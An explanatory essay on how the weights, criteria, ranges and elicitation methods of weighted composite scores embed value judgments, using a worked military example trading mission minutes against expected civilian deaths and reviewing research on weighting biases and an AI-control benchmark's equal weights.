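# Value judgments in the weights of composite scores for decision-support AI

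## What a weighted score is and what its weights mean

A composite score is a single number that combines several measurements of the same option. Magazines publish them for universities and cars, and several organisations now publish them for the safety of AI models. The score is usually a weighted sum. Whoever builds it puts the measurements on a common scale, multiplies each by a number called a weight, and adds the results. Each thing that counts towards the total is called a criterion.

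The arithmetic of a weighted score is simple, but the weights are harder to interpret because each one sets how much of one criterion a person may give up for a gain on another. The trade-off may be between legroom and price when a person compares cars, or between time and civilian deaths when software compares military plans.

### What decision-support AI does with a score

Decision-support AI is software that predicts, ranks or recommends options while a person formally decides. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describe such systems by their functions. A system may flag relevant information, predict events such as enemy troop movements, or recommend a target or a course of action, and some systems do only one of these. An autonomous weapon applies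 force without further human input, whereas a wrong output from a decision-support system does harm only if a person acts on it. But Blanchard and Bruun point out that a tool that prioritises targets also affects which ones its user looks at before deciding.

Software needs a composite score when it has to rank options that differ on several criteria. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose a military planning system that would simulate each friendly plan against the most likely enemy plan, compare the plans on probability of success, estimated damage and reliability, and recommend the best. The system is meant to consider the plans' strengths and weaknesses "comprehensively", which a programmer can't implement until someone defines it as a rule. A later passage says to select the plan with the highest likelihood of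 success, a rule that gives no weight to damage.

Most military systems of this type are still in research and development, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), though armed forces are now fielding some. The scoring method these systems can use is much older.

### Where the method came from

Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a family of methods for comparing options on several conflicting criteria. Military research money helped pay for its early years. *Decisionmaking Among Multiple-Attribute Alternatives* (MacCrimmon, 1968), written for the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, surveyed ten approaches, including additive weighting, and compared them on a simplified choice between weapon systems. It concluded that combining methods would often be more feasible than using any one alone. *Preferences for Multi-Attributed Alternatives* (Raiffa, 1969) took examples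 from rail-corridor transport and medical treatment. Economists and psychologists had been working on the underlying theory since the early 1960s (Bouyssou and Pirlot, *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*). They wanted to know when preferences over several dimensions can be represented by numbers that add up, as the lengths of rods do.

The main book in the field is *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. Raiffa and Keeney (1975) had circulated the manuscript as *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*. In *Tradeoffs Under Certainty*, a chapter of the reissued book, Keeney and Raiffa (1993) reduce the problem to how much achievement on one objective the decision-maker will give up for a fixed improvement on another. They did not think that mathematics would settle this. Bell, Keeney and Raiffa (1977),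 in *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions*, note that the trade may be between dollars and lives, and that there is "no magic formula" for making it.

### The weighted sum

The formula itself is short:

S = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(xᵢ)

S is the total score of an option. The letter i stands for each criterion in turn, and Σ means adding across all of them. The raw result on criterion i is xᵢ, for example 20 minutes. The function vᵢ converts that result into a number from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and wᵢ is the weight of criterion i. By convention, the weights add up to 1.

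The simplest choice for vᵢ is a straight line. The builder of the score picks the worst and best values of the criterion's range, and vᵢ rises steadily from one to the other. Where less is better, as with time and deaths, vᵢ is the worst value minus the result, divided by the width of the range.

A mission has two possible plans. Plan A takes 20 minutes, with 4 expected civilian deaths. Plan B takes 45 minutes, with 1 expected civilian death. Time ranges from 0 to 60 minutes, deaths range from 0 to 10, and both weights are 0.5.

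| | Time | Expected deaths | Scaled time | Scaled deaths | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 20 min | 4 | 40 ÷ 60 = 0.667 | 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6 | 0.633 |
| Plan B | 45 min | 1 | 15 ÷ 60 = 0.25 | 9 ÷ 10 = 0.9 | 0.575 |

Software that ranks by this score puts Plan A first.

### The exchange rate inside the weights

Why does A win? Suppose a plan improves by one unit on criterion i, say by one death fewer. Its scaled result rises by 1 ÷ rangeᵢ (here the width of the range), so its total rises by wᵢ ÷ rangeᵢ. Now let the same plan get worse on criterion j by t units. Its total falls by t × wⱼ ÷ rangeⱼ. The total ends up where it started if the gain equals the loss, and solving for t gives

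t = (wᵢ ÷ rangeᵢ) ÷ (wⱼ ÷ rangeⱼ)

This t is the exchange rate, the number of units of criterion j that offset one unit of criterion i. In the example, one fewer expected death adds 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.05 to the score, and one fewer minute adds 0.5 ÷ 60, or about 0.0083. Dividing the first by the second gives 6, so one expected death counts as much as six minutes.

This is easy to check, because a variant of Plan A with 3 deaths and 26 minutes also scores 0.633. Plans A and B can also be compared without scores by converting deaths to minutes. Plan B has three fewer expected deaths, which are worth 18 minutes at this rate, but it takes 25 minutes longer, so it loses by 7 minutes. Plan B would win at any rate above 8⅓ minutes per death.

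Nobody explicitly chose the rate of six minutes per civilian death. It follows from the ranges, 0 to 60 minutes and 0 to 10 deaths, which perhaps different people set, and from the weights of 0.5 each. A different range would have produced a different rate from the same weights. Somebody quite possibly chose equal weights because they seemed neutral, but they make the full range of time worth exactly as much as the full range of deaths. An instantaneous mission with ten civilian deaths and an hour-long mission with none therefore both score 0.5, an equivalence that an officer might well hesitate to sign.

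The textbook chapter *Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017) says that weighting "sets the 'exchange rates'" between scales that otherwise have no common unit. People usually read weights of 0.5 and 0.5 as "time and lives are equally important", but the chapter argues that questions about the importance of whole criteria are meaningless, even though people readily answer them. For example, the question of whether saving money matters more than saving lives has no answer until it is made specific, such as by asking how much to pay for a safety feature that saves a stated number of lives.

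Some users of the method do write the rate down. *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield* (DeWees, Umphres and Tung, 2021) gives the example of a commander who assigns 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and −500 to losing a fighter jet. She should then be indifferent between sinking one carrier at no loss and sinking two carriers at the loss of two fighters, since both come to 1,000 points. Because she can see this consequence, she can test the points against her own judgment, and if she strongly prefers one of the outcomes, the points are wrong and she should change them.

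Exchange rates can also vary. In an example from Bouyssou and Pirlot, a consultant choosing an office would accept five more minutes of commuting if the share of clients living nearby rose from 70 to 78 per cent, a gain of eight points. Starting from 78 per cent, the consultant might require a gain of ten points for the same five minutes. The formula above yields one fixed rate only because both scales are straight lines. If a scale curves, its slope at the plan's position replaces 1 ÷ range, and the rate changes from plan to plan. Using straight lines is also a choice, and it means that the tenth death is worth as many minutes as the first.

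### Predictions and value judgments in the same sum

The 20 minutes and the 4 deaths are predictions. Investigators can compare them with what happened, and a better model of the roads or the blast would improve them. The weight of six minutes per death is not a prediction, so investigators could not discover after the mission that the correct weight was nine minutes.

Changing either an estimate or a weight can reverse the ranking. If analysts raise the estimate for Plan A from four deaths to six, its score drops to 0.533 and Plan B comes first. If the estimate stays at four but a death counts as ten minutes, Plan B also comes first. The two corrections look the same on a screen. Someone who knows about explosives and buildings should make the first, but that knowledge gives them no special authority over the second.

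DeWees and colleagues, two US Air Force majors and a lieutenant when they wrote, use this difference to divide work between humans and machines. They split a choice into four steps: list the alternatives, define the possible results of each, estimate how likely each result is, and decide how much each is worth. They think machines should lead on the first three, because people are bad at combining probabilities and cannot explore many alternatives quickly, and that humans should keep the fourth. They allow commanders to put their values into the system in advance so that it can then run at machine speed, but this depends heavily on commanders having actually done so. In the two-plan example, no commander had, and the software still produced a ranking.

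Human approval does not fix this by itself. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for Brazil's armed forces, would require human approval for every recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems, with a justification traceable to the data sources behind it. This sensible requirement would let the officer trace the figure of four deaths to its source. But the exchange rate has no data source, so an officer who sees scores of 0.633 and 0.575 and approves the recommendation has accepted a rate of six minutes per death without seeing it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must determine its lawfulness and remain accountable for doing so, whatever tools they use.

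Prediction and value judgment are not completely separate. "Four expected deaths" may mean almost certainly four, or an even chance of eight and none. An analyst who reports only the average treats these as equally bad, which already expresses an attitude to risk. Morton notes that uncertain events call for a different procedure, which derives the scores from choices between gambles.

### When criteria can be added at all

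Adding scores assumes that the value of a change on one criterion does not depend on the level of another. Decision analysts call this preferential independence. Bouyssou and Pirlot observe that most of them accept it as a matter of course, although counterexamples are easy to find. Most gourmets prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so no fixed number of points for red wine can be right. Morton describes a house-buyer who values extra space at a low price, when there is money left over for parties, but at a high price sees it only as more floor to clean. Health economists face the same problem with length and quality of life. Zero extra years of life are worth nothing however good the health, so they multiply the two instead of adding them.

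The weighted sum could fail in the same way for the mission plans. If speed matters mainly because a hostile crowd may gather, and a crowd gathers only if civilians have died, then saving a minute is very valuable in a plan with four deaths and has almost no value in a plan with none. The weighted sum would add 0.0083 for that minute in both plans.

Many analysts reply that such failures come from a bad choice of criteria. Morton gives the example of a buyer who wants a park or a swimming pool nearby but does not care about having both. Replacing the two criteria with one, facilities for exercise, removes the problem. In the mission, planners could measure the danger to their own troops directly instead of using minutes as a stand-in. Morton suggests testing criteria by asking whether the person can value a result on one without first asking about the others.

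With exactly two criteria, such as deaths and speed, a weighted sum requires more than that fewer deaths are better at every speed and faster is better at every death toll. Two time savings that are equally valuable at one death toll must also be equally valuable at any other. Suppose a commander would accept at most a rise from 0 to 1 expected death to cut a mission from 60 minutes to 50, and the same to cut it from 30 to 20. If the commander would accept at most a rise from 5 deaths to 6 for the first saving, the same must be true for the second. Mathematicians call this the Reidemeister condition, and Morton shows that anyone whose preferences fit a weighted sum must satisfy it. With three or more criteria, the usual test is whether the trade-offs within any group of them stay the same when the remaining ones change.

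Even these conditions guarantee only a correct order. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) criticises published applications that justify an additive score by citing preferential independence without mentioning the further assumption that people can judge how strongly they prefer one result to another, as well as which they prefer. Without that assumption, the commander can conclude that Plan A ranks above Plan B under the chosen weights, but the gap of 0.058 between them does not measure how much better A is.

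## Choosing what is counted and how it is scaled

Before anyone sets a weight, the builder of a score has to decide which criteria to include and how to convert each measurement into a number between 0 and 1. Either of these seemingly technical decisions can change how many minutes offset a death, even if the weights stay the same.

### What goes in and what stays out

A criterion missing from the score has a weight of zero. Suppose Plan A would also cut off a district's water supply and Plan B would not. The score has no term for water, so Plan A still leads by 0.633 to 0.575, and it would lead by the same margin if it cut off ten districts. All else equal, a plan that saves one second ranks higher no matter how much water is lost. Some military scores leave out civilians in the same way.

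People rarely give a criterion an explicit weight of zero. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, collected 2,944 weights from 61 environmental and energy decisions, and only 142 were zero. When a criterion is left out, it is more likely that nobody thought of it. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, describe experiments in which people typically named about half as many objectives for a decision as they could recognise as relevant on a list. Checklists therefore help, but someone must still think of the criteria to put on them.

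Leaving out a criterion can be harmless. If every plan uses the same amount of fuel, fuel cannot affect the ranking. Analysts may also leave out a criterion so that they can compare it with the total score separately. In three of the cases that Marttunen and colleagues studied, analysts did this with costs, for example by plotting them against the score on a graph. This works if a person looks at the comparison, but not if software sorts the options by score alone.

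Counting something twice is the opposite mistake. Suppose minutes matter only as a stand-in for the danger to the troops. If planners keep minutes, add danger as a third criterion, and estimate it from the minutes, the two scaled results are identical. With a weight of 1/3 on each criterion, time has an effective weight of 2/3, and one death counts as three minutes instead of six. Plan A's lead grows to 0.644 against 0.467. An AI ranking that includes two tests of nearly the same ability has the same problem.

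Including two measures in a score isn't double counting just because they are correlated. Slow plans may also tend to be deadlier, but a planner who cares about speed and lives for separate reasons should count both. To check whether the reasons are separate, the planner can imagine that the danger to the troops is fixed and ask whether the extra minutes would still matter. If they wouldn't, the score should leave out minutes.

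### Splitting a criterion into parts

A criterion can also gain weight just because someone describes it in more detail. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight value trees, which are diagrams that divide broad objectives into more specific ones. Every tree had the same three objectives, but the number of attributes used to specify them ranged from three to six. People gave significantly more weight to the more detailed parts of the tree. This happened with several weighting methods, though the effect was somewhat weaker with those that inferred weights from judgments of whole options.

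Suppose planners divide "performance" into time, fuel, surprise and communications but leave "civilian harm" as one item. Someone who spreads 100 points evenly over the five items gives performance 80 and civilian harm 20, without deciding that performance matters four times as much. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) model this effect roughly as people starting from equal weights and then adjusting them too little.

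*On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) criticizes early researchers for drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages. In one of its examples, the average weight of an objective rose from 0.47 to 0.64 when it was split into four parts, but one participant in the group barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.79. For other individuals, splitting a criterion lowered its weight. So splitting does distort weights, but nobody can correct a particular commander's weights by subtracting a standard amount.

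Most analysts ask for weights in stages, first for the broad objectives and then for the parts of each. Marttunen and colleagues compared the largest and smallest branches of uneven trees of objectives in 103 sets of weights gathered this way. In 71 per cent of the sets, the parts in the smallest branch had the higher average weight. In about a third, the two branches had nearly equal totals regardless of how many parts they contained. Dividing an objective into more parts then lowers the weight of each part instead of raising the objective's total. Some of the small branches may have contained the more important parts, since the participants' true weights are unknown.

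Warning people about the splitting bias does not reliably prevent it. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tried instruction and training with local residents and students in a real case about regulating a lake and river. According to Marttunen and colleagues, the bias appeared even when participants were told to avoid it.

### The range

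In the two-plan example, the range for deaths was 0 to 10. Suppose somebody changes it to 0 to 5, perhaps because no recent mission has killed more than five civilians. The predictions and the weights of 0.5 stay the same.

| | Scaled time | Scaled deaths (0–10) | Score | Scaled deaths (0–5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.667 | 0.6 | 0.633 | 0.2 | 0.433 |
| Plan B | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.575 | 0.8 | 0.525 |

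Plan B now ranks first. One fewer death adds 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.1 to the score instead of 0.05, so it counts as much as 12 minutes instead of six. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* (2008) warns that when a weighted average's weights are held constant, the ranking depends on the choice of scales.

Neither range is wrong in itself. A commander who wants to keep the rate of six minutes can use 0 to 5, but must then lower the weight of deaths to 1/3 and raise that of time to 2/3. Plan A then wins again, by 0.511 to 0.433. In general, if a range shrinks, its weight must shrink in proportion, and then all the weights must be rescaled to add up to 1.

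The range also affects the scores of plans that fall outside it. If the range is 0 to 5 expected deaths and the software raises any negative scaled score to 0, a plan with 20 expected deaths scores the same as a plan with 5.

Many analysts use a local scale, which gives the worst option on the list a score of 0 on each criterion and the best a score of 1. If Plan A takes 20 minutes with 4 deaths and Plan B takes 45 minutes with 1 death, each plan scores 1 on one criterion and 0 on the other, and equal weights produce a tie. Adding Plan C, which takes 70 minutes with 3 deaths, breaks the tie. Nobody should choose Plan C, because Plan B is faster and has fewer deaths, but it widens the range for time and so raises Plan B's score to 0.75 while Plan A's stays at 0.5. If Plan C had instead taken 30 minutes with 8 deaths, Plan A would have won by 0.786 to 0.5. Software that generates its own options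 could therefore change its recommendation by adding an option that nobody should choose.

Local scales can also magnify trivial differences. In *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, Monat (2009) gives the example of a buyer who assigns price a weight of 0.7 and chooses between cars costing $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. On a local scale, the cheapest car scores 10 for price and the most expensive scores 0. The cheapest therefore wins, although it is no better than the others on anything else and the prices differ by only about one per cent. Monat recommends a global scale, which runs from a price the buyer considers terrible to one the buyer considers excellent. If those prices are $20,000 and $12,000, the three cars score between 4.9 and 5.1 for price, and the best car wins.

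### Do people adjust their weights?

The choice of range matters largely because people adjust their weights too little when the range changes. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found this by varying the ranges and comparing people's weights with those the theory requires. The bias appeared both when people judged the ratios of weights directly and when weights were derived by regression, though it was smaller with regression.

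Monat reports the results on von Nitzsch and Weber's index, where 1 means full adjustment and 0 means none. Their own results ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) reports two experiments that compared three ways of asking for weights.

| Question | Range sensitivity in Fischer's experiments |
|---|---|
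| How important is each criterion? | 0.12 |
| How much does a move from worst to best on each criterion matter? (swing weighting) | 0.62 |
| How much of one criterion would offset a change on another? | 0.63–0.78 |

Partly adjusting the weight may not be enough to preserve the ranking. When the range for deaths is cut to 0–5, the weight of deaths should fall from 0.5 to 0.333. If a commander lowers it only halfway, to about 0.417, each death is worth about 8.6 minutes. The ranking reverses at 8⅓ minutes, so Plan B wins by 0.479 to 0.472.

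Participants may have a range of their own in mind and ignore the one they are given. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggested this explanation after they asked students to weight criteria for apartments and natural gas plants and found that changing the options hardly affected the weights. This would make the students' answers more reasonable, but the score would still be wrong, because the software would multiply a weight that fits one range by results scaled to another. Marttunen and colleagues mention a wind-farm study in which one stakeholder gave a one-point change in public acceptance, on a ten-point scale, seven times the weight of a €117 million difference in investment costs. The stakeholder may have meant this, but was more probably thinking about public acceptance in general.

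Monat would accept that people think this way and let them choose the ends of the scale. In a test, all 42 graduate students and staff ended up with the car that was best on everything except price, where the difference was negligible. However, Monat had designed the test to expose the weakness of local scales, and the participants disagreed widely about the ends, with their worst price ranging from $22,000 to $60,000. That disagreement is fine when each person is buying a car, but a military system that many commanders share needs one range, and whoever chooses it helps to set how the criteria trade off against each other for all of them.

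### Straight lines and curves

After the range comes the shape of the value function between its ends. A curve, unlike a straight line, makes the cost of a death depend on how many others the plan already involves. For example, the function v = 1 − √(x ÷ 10), where x is the number of deaths, falls steeply at first and then flattens. The function v = 1 − (x ÷ 10)² does the reverse. With both weights at 0.5 and the original ranges, they give these rates:

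| Change in expected deaths | Straight line | Flattening curve | Steepening curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 1 | 6 min | 19 min | 0.6 min |
| From 9 to 10 | 6 min | 3 min | 11.4 min |
| From 4 to 1 | 18 min | 19 min | 9 min |
| From 9 to 6 | 18 min | 10 min | 27 min |

On the flattening curve, saving three people is worth 19 minutes if four would otherwise die, but only 10 minutes if nine would. One justification is that the first death can have consequences that later ones don't repeat, such as turning a town against the troops. The curve also resembles how people react to numbers, but that is a weak moral argument for it. Morton and Fasolo describe studies in which people would pay quite similar amounts to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 wildfowl, and conclude that feelings do not scale and that people need to supplement them with calculation. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015),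 in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, list the logarithmic response, a flattening of this kind, among the biases that analysts should correct.

The main objection to the flattening curve is that the tenth person to die loses as much as the first. An army that added up its scores across missions would also do better under this curve by concentrating the deaths, since ten missions with one death each lose 3.16 points of scaled value in total, while one mission with ten deaths loses only 1. The steepening curve has the opposite fault, because ten missions with one death each lose a tenth as many points as one mission with ten. Its defenders could reply that a village may recover from one death but not from ten. On a straight line, the total is the same however the deaths are spread across missions.

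If the town's hostility or the village's survival is what matters, planners can make it a separate criterion and still score deaths on a linear scale, but they then have to avoid counting the deaths again there. A curved scale makes more sense for time, because the tenth minute saved may be useless if the troops needed only nine.

### From counts to ratings

Some composite scores replace counts with ratings such as low, medium and high. Suppose "low" means up to one expected death and scores 1, "medium" means up to five and scores 0.5, and "high" means more than five and scores 0. Plan A is medium and Plan B is low, so Plan B has the higher composite score, 0.625 to 0.583. If an analyst raises the upper limit of "low" from one death to four, both plans are low and Plan A has the higher composite score, 0.833 to 0.625.

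Extra deaths within a band do not change the score. Under the original limits, a rise from two deaths to five has no effect, but a rise from five to six carries the same penalty as an extra 30 minutes. It is hard to think of a moral view that would support this. The usual defence is the practical one that predictions of deaths are rough and "medium" implies less precision than "4". But the software still converts "medium" into exactly 0.5. An analyst can show that the estimate is rough by giving a range of deaths, such as two to seven, and calculating the score at both ends.

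## Where the weights come from

After choosing the criteria and their ranges, the builder of a composite score can ask someone for the weights, make them all equal, or compute them from the data. These methods can produce very different exchange rates between the criteria, and with some of them the builder never asks anybody how much a death matters.

### Asking how important each criterion is

The quickest method is direct rating. An analyst asks a commander to divide 100 points among the criteria according to their importance. The commander gives 80 points to civilian deaths and 20 to time, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

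The formula treats the full range of deaths as worth four times the full range of time. But if nobody showed her the ranges, she can't have meant that, and probably meant only that lives matter much more than speed in general. The software will nevertheless combine her 80 and 20 with whatever ranges the builder picked. If time runs from 0 to 60 minutes, her answer has these consequences:

| Range for deaths | Minutes that offset one death |
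|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 48 |
| 0 to 10 | 24 |
| 0 to 100 | 2.4 |

A builder might choose a range of 0 to 100 civilian deaths out of concern for civilians, so that the score can reflect a massacre. If the weights stay the same, each death then counts for a tenth of what it did on a range of 0 to 10. Showing the commander the ranges would help only if she took them into account, and in Fischer's experiments people who rated importance directly hardly adjusted for the ranges.

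### Asking about a stated change

Swing weighting asks people to judge how valuable it would be to move each criterion across its range, from its worst level to its best. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997) describe the steps in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*. The analyst asks the person to imagine having an option with the worst result on every criterion, then asks which criterion she would first move to its best level. That move gets 100 points. She then picks the next most valuable move, gives it fewer points, and continues until she has rated every criterion.

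The worst plan in the mission example takes 60 minutes and has 10 expected deaths. The commander would first cut the deaths to zero, so that change gets 100 points, and she gives 25 points to cutting the time to zero. Dividing by the total of 125 gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2, which imply a rate of 24 minutes per death. The weights are the same as before, but this time she has answered the question that the formula depends on. If the range were 0 to 5 deaths, a consistent commander would give time 50 points, which keeps the rate at 24 minutes per death.

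In a related method, SMART, the person ranks the moves, gives the least important one 10 points and works upwards. The psychologist Ward Edwards developed it for public decisions. His report *How to Use Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement for Social Decision-Making* (Edwards, 1976), sponsored by the Pentagon's research agency, takes as a premise that decisions do and should depend on values as well as probabilities. Edwards later co-wrote a list of the original procedure's shortcomings, which stressed that importance has to refer to the ranges.

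The trade-off method measures the exchange rate between time and deaths directly. The commander compares two imaginary plans, one that takes 10 minutes with 4 deaths and another with 3 deaths, and says how long the second could take before she stopped preferring it. If she says 34 minutes, one death is worth 24 minutes to her, and the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 follow from the ranges.

This question is the most transparent, but people find it difficult. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen asked such questions of people choosing between jobs, and 35 of 373 gave answers that implied zero weight for a criterion they had listed themselves. In effect, they treated a job with the highest salary and the worst career prospects as no better than a job with the worst of both. Another 36 were perfectly consistent, but only because they made every criterion equally important. A commander might also find it repugnant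 to say how many minutes a death is worth. The swing question is easier to answer partly because it makes that trade less visible.

### Comparing criteria in pairs

In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, people compare two criteria at a time and judge which is more important and by how much. They usually answer in words, which Saaty's scale converts into ratios. "Slightly more important" means 3 times as important, "strongly" means 5 times and "extremely" means 9 times. Software then finds the weights that best fit all the ratios (the principal eigenvector of the matrix of ratios).

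Finnish researchers have proposed a "balanced" scale, on which "slightly" means 1.5 and "strongly" means 2.33, although "extremely" still means 9. If planners add danger to the troops as a third criterion, a commander's answers might be as follows:

| Comparison | Answer | Saaty's scale | Balanced scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths against troop danger | Slightly more important | 3 | 1.5 |
| Troop danger against time | Slightly more important | 3 | 1.5 |
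| Deaths against time | Strongly more important | 5 | 2.33 |

For the same words from the commander, Saaty's scale gives weights of 0.64 for deaths, 0.26 for troop danger and 0.10 for time, while the balanced scale gives 0.48, 0.31 and 0.21. With the original ranges, a death counts as much as about 36 minutes on Saaty's scale and 14 on the balanced scale.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen gave each scale to a different group of participants and found that the two groups chose the verbal answers about equally often. If people had been thinking about the ratios, a change in the numbers should have changed the words they picked. They seem to have attended to the words, in which case the designer's conversion table determines much of the exchange rate.

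An analyst using AHP asks more questions than the weights require, which can reveal inconsistent answers. The commander's first two answers on Saaty's scale imply that deaths are nine times as important as time, while her third implies five times, and the analyst can ask her about the conflict. But the standard AHP question is about importance and doesn't specify amounts, so it has the same defect as direct rating.

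### Using only the order

Some analysts think people can rank criteria reliably but can't put numbers on them. They ask only for the ranking and leave the rest to a formula. The usual one, the rank-order centroid, gives the criterion in place i out of n the weight

wᵢ = (1 ÷ n) × (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n)

One way to turn a ranking of criteria into weights is to average all the sets of weights that agree with the ranking. With two criteria, the first gets 0.75 and the second 0.25. With three, the weights are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11.

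A commander who ranks the move in deaths above the move in time has therefore accepted 18 minutes per death, whether she thinks the first move is slightly more valuable or fifty times more valuable. If the planners add a third criterion and she ranks it last, the rate drops to 13.2 minutes per death, although her opinion of deaths and time hasn't changed. The formula is a reasonable guess for someone who knows only the ranking, but for a decision about lives it would be better to also ask her how much more valuable the first move is.

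### The same person, different weights

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen tested whether these methods lead to the same weights for the same person, in an internet experiment with 407 people, mostly students. Each participant named three jobs relevant to them, chose two to five criteria and rated the jobs. They then weighted the criteria by five methods in random order: direct rating, SMART, swing weighting, trade-offs and a version of AHP.

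For 69 per cent of the participants, the same job came first under all five methods, and for 56 per cent, all three jobs ranked in the same order. So for nearly a third of the participants, the recommended job depended on which questionnaire they used. Participants were about equally happy with the scores from every method, so their satisfaction doesn't help to choose between the methods.

| Method | Average ratio of largest to smallest weight, five criteria |
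|---|---|
| Swing weighting | 3.5 |
| Direct rating | 3.9 |
| Trade-offs | 4.8 |
| SMART | 6.2 |
| AHP, Saaty's scale | 7.1 to 7.4 |

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen argue that people draw on a few convenient numbers. In swing weighting, 62 per cent of participants used only multiples of ten. Someone who starts with 100 and 80 for two criteria may continue with 50 for a third, so the numbers show little more than how that person ranks the criteria.

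The experiment overstates how well direct rating works, because participants saw the ranges when they gave direct ratings, and many had already answered swing questions about the same criteria. Choosing a job also suits all the methods, since people know what they want from a job and chose the criteria themselves. Weights for civilian deaths seem unlikely to be more stable. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen recommend using more than one method, which takes little extra work, and a disagreement between methods at least gives the commander a reason to reconsider.

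### Equal weights

Many builders weight every criterion equally, and they can cite a famous result in support. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) used test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college to predict how faculty at the University of Oregon would later rate psychology graduate students. The equally weighted sum of these predictors had a correlation of 0.48 with the later ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for weights fitted statistically to past students and tested on new ones, and 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgments, though Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students for that last comparison.

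*The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) retells Dawes's example of predicting a couple's happiness by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued.

Equal weights do well in these cases for two reasons. They aren't estimated from the data, so they can't pick up chance patterns in a small sample as fitted weights do. And when the predictors tend to rise together, as grades and test scores do, almost any positive weights rank people similarly.

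However, Dawes could check which weights best predicted the faculty ratings and the couples' reports of their happiness, because these existed independently of the weights. Nobody can check an exchange rate between deaths and minutes that way. His result therefore supports using equal weights to forecast deaths from several indicators, but not to trade deaths against minutes.

The second reason also fails for most real choices. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, points out that nobody needs a score if one option is best on everything. Once a planner discards every option that another beats on every criterion, the remaining options do well on one criterion at the expense of another, so the criteria are negatively correlated across them. Plans A and B are an extreme case, because the faster plan is the deadlier one.

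McClelland worked out how much this matters. Let w be the true weight of one of two criteria, and r the correlation between the criteria across the options, with equal variances. The share of the variation in the true scores that equal weights capture is then

(1 + r) ÷ 2, divided by 1 − 2w(1 − w)(1 − r)

If the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, equal weights capture 92 per cent of the variance in the true scores when r is 0.5, and 80 per cent when r is 0. When r is −0.93, which McClelland considers typical of a moderate trade-off, they capture only about 12 per cent. At that correlation, anyone whose true weight for deaths is above 0.58 would get closer to their own scores by ignoring time than by weighting the two equally. McClelland adds that correlation isn't quite the right test, since the purpose is to make a decision. Little is lost if equal weights lead to a second-best option that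 is nearly as good as the best.

### Is equal weighting neutral?

A better defence of equal weights is that they are neutral between dimensions. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) make this defence in *EmbodiedGovBench*, their benchmark of whether robots stay under control. It checks whether a robot uses only permitted capabilities, recovers properly from failures, copes with software upgrades, and lets people override and audit it. The benchmark has 18 metrics in four families and 22 weights, which by default are equal within each level. Qin and colleagues admit that they haven't calibrated the weights, but call equal weighting a "neutral default that does not privilege any dimension a priori".

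Giving each family a quarter of the total doesn't weight the metrics equally, because the families contain three, four, five and six metrics. A metric in the smallest family, such as the rate of unauthorised actions, has a weight of 8.3 per cent, while one in the largest, such as the completeness of the audit record, has 4.2 per cent. If a robot's rate of unauthorised actions rises by 10 percentage points, an audit record that is 20 points more complete offsets the rise, with the other metrics unchanged. That may be a fair exchange, but someone would have to argue for it. Giving all 18 metrics the same weight would be just as "equal", and would double the weight of the largest family relative to the smallest.

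Qin and colleagues also ran four robot-control systems through 125 simulated household scenarios and found the same ranking under three sets of weights. This is weak evidence that the weights don't matter, because the winner has the highest score in three of the four families and is only 0.003 behind in the fourth. It would come first under almost any weights. The real trade-off is between the score and task success, which has no weight in it. The winner completed 70 per cent of its tasks, while the others completed 88 to 90 per cent.

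Qin and colleagues publish the four family scores beside the total and recommend testing other weights, which counts in the benchmark's favour. Readers who disagree with the weights can recalculate the total. Equal weights are a sensible placeholder if the builder labels them as one.

### Weights computed from the data

Some methods use no human answers. Wolny (2025), in *Comparison of Key Weighting Methods in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, follows a common practice in calling these "objective" and swing weighting, direct rating and AHP "subjective". The best-known "objective" method is entropy weighting. Entropy measures how evenly a total is spread over its parts. For two parts, it is 1 if they are equal and 0 if one part has everything.

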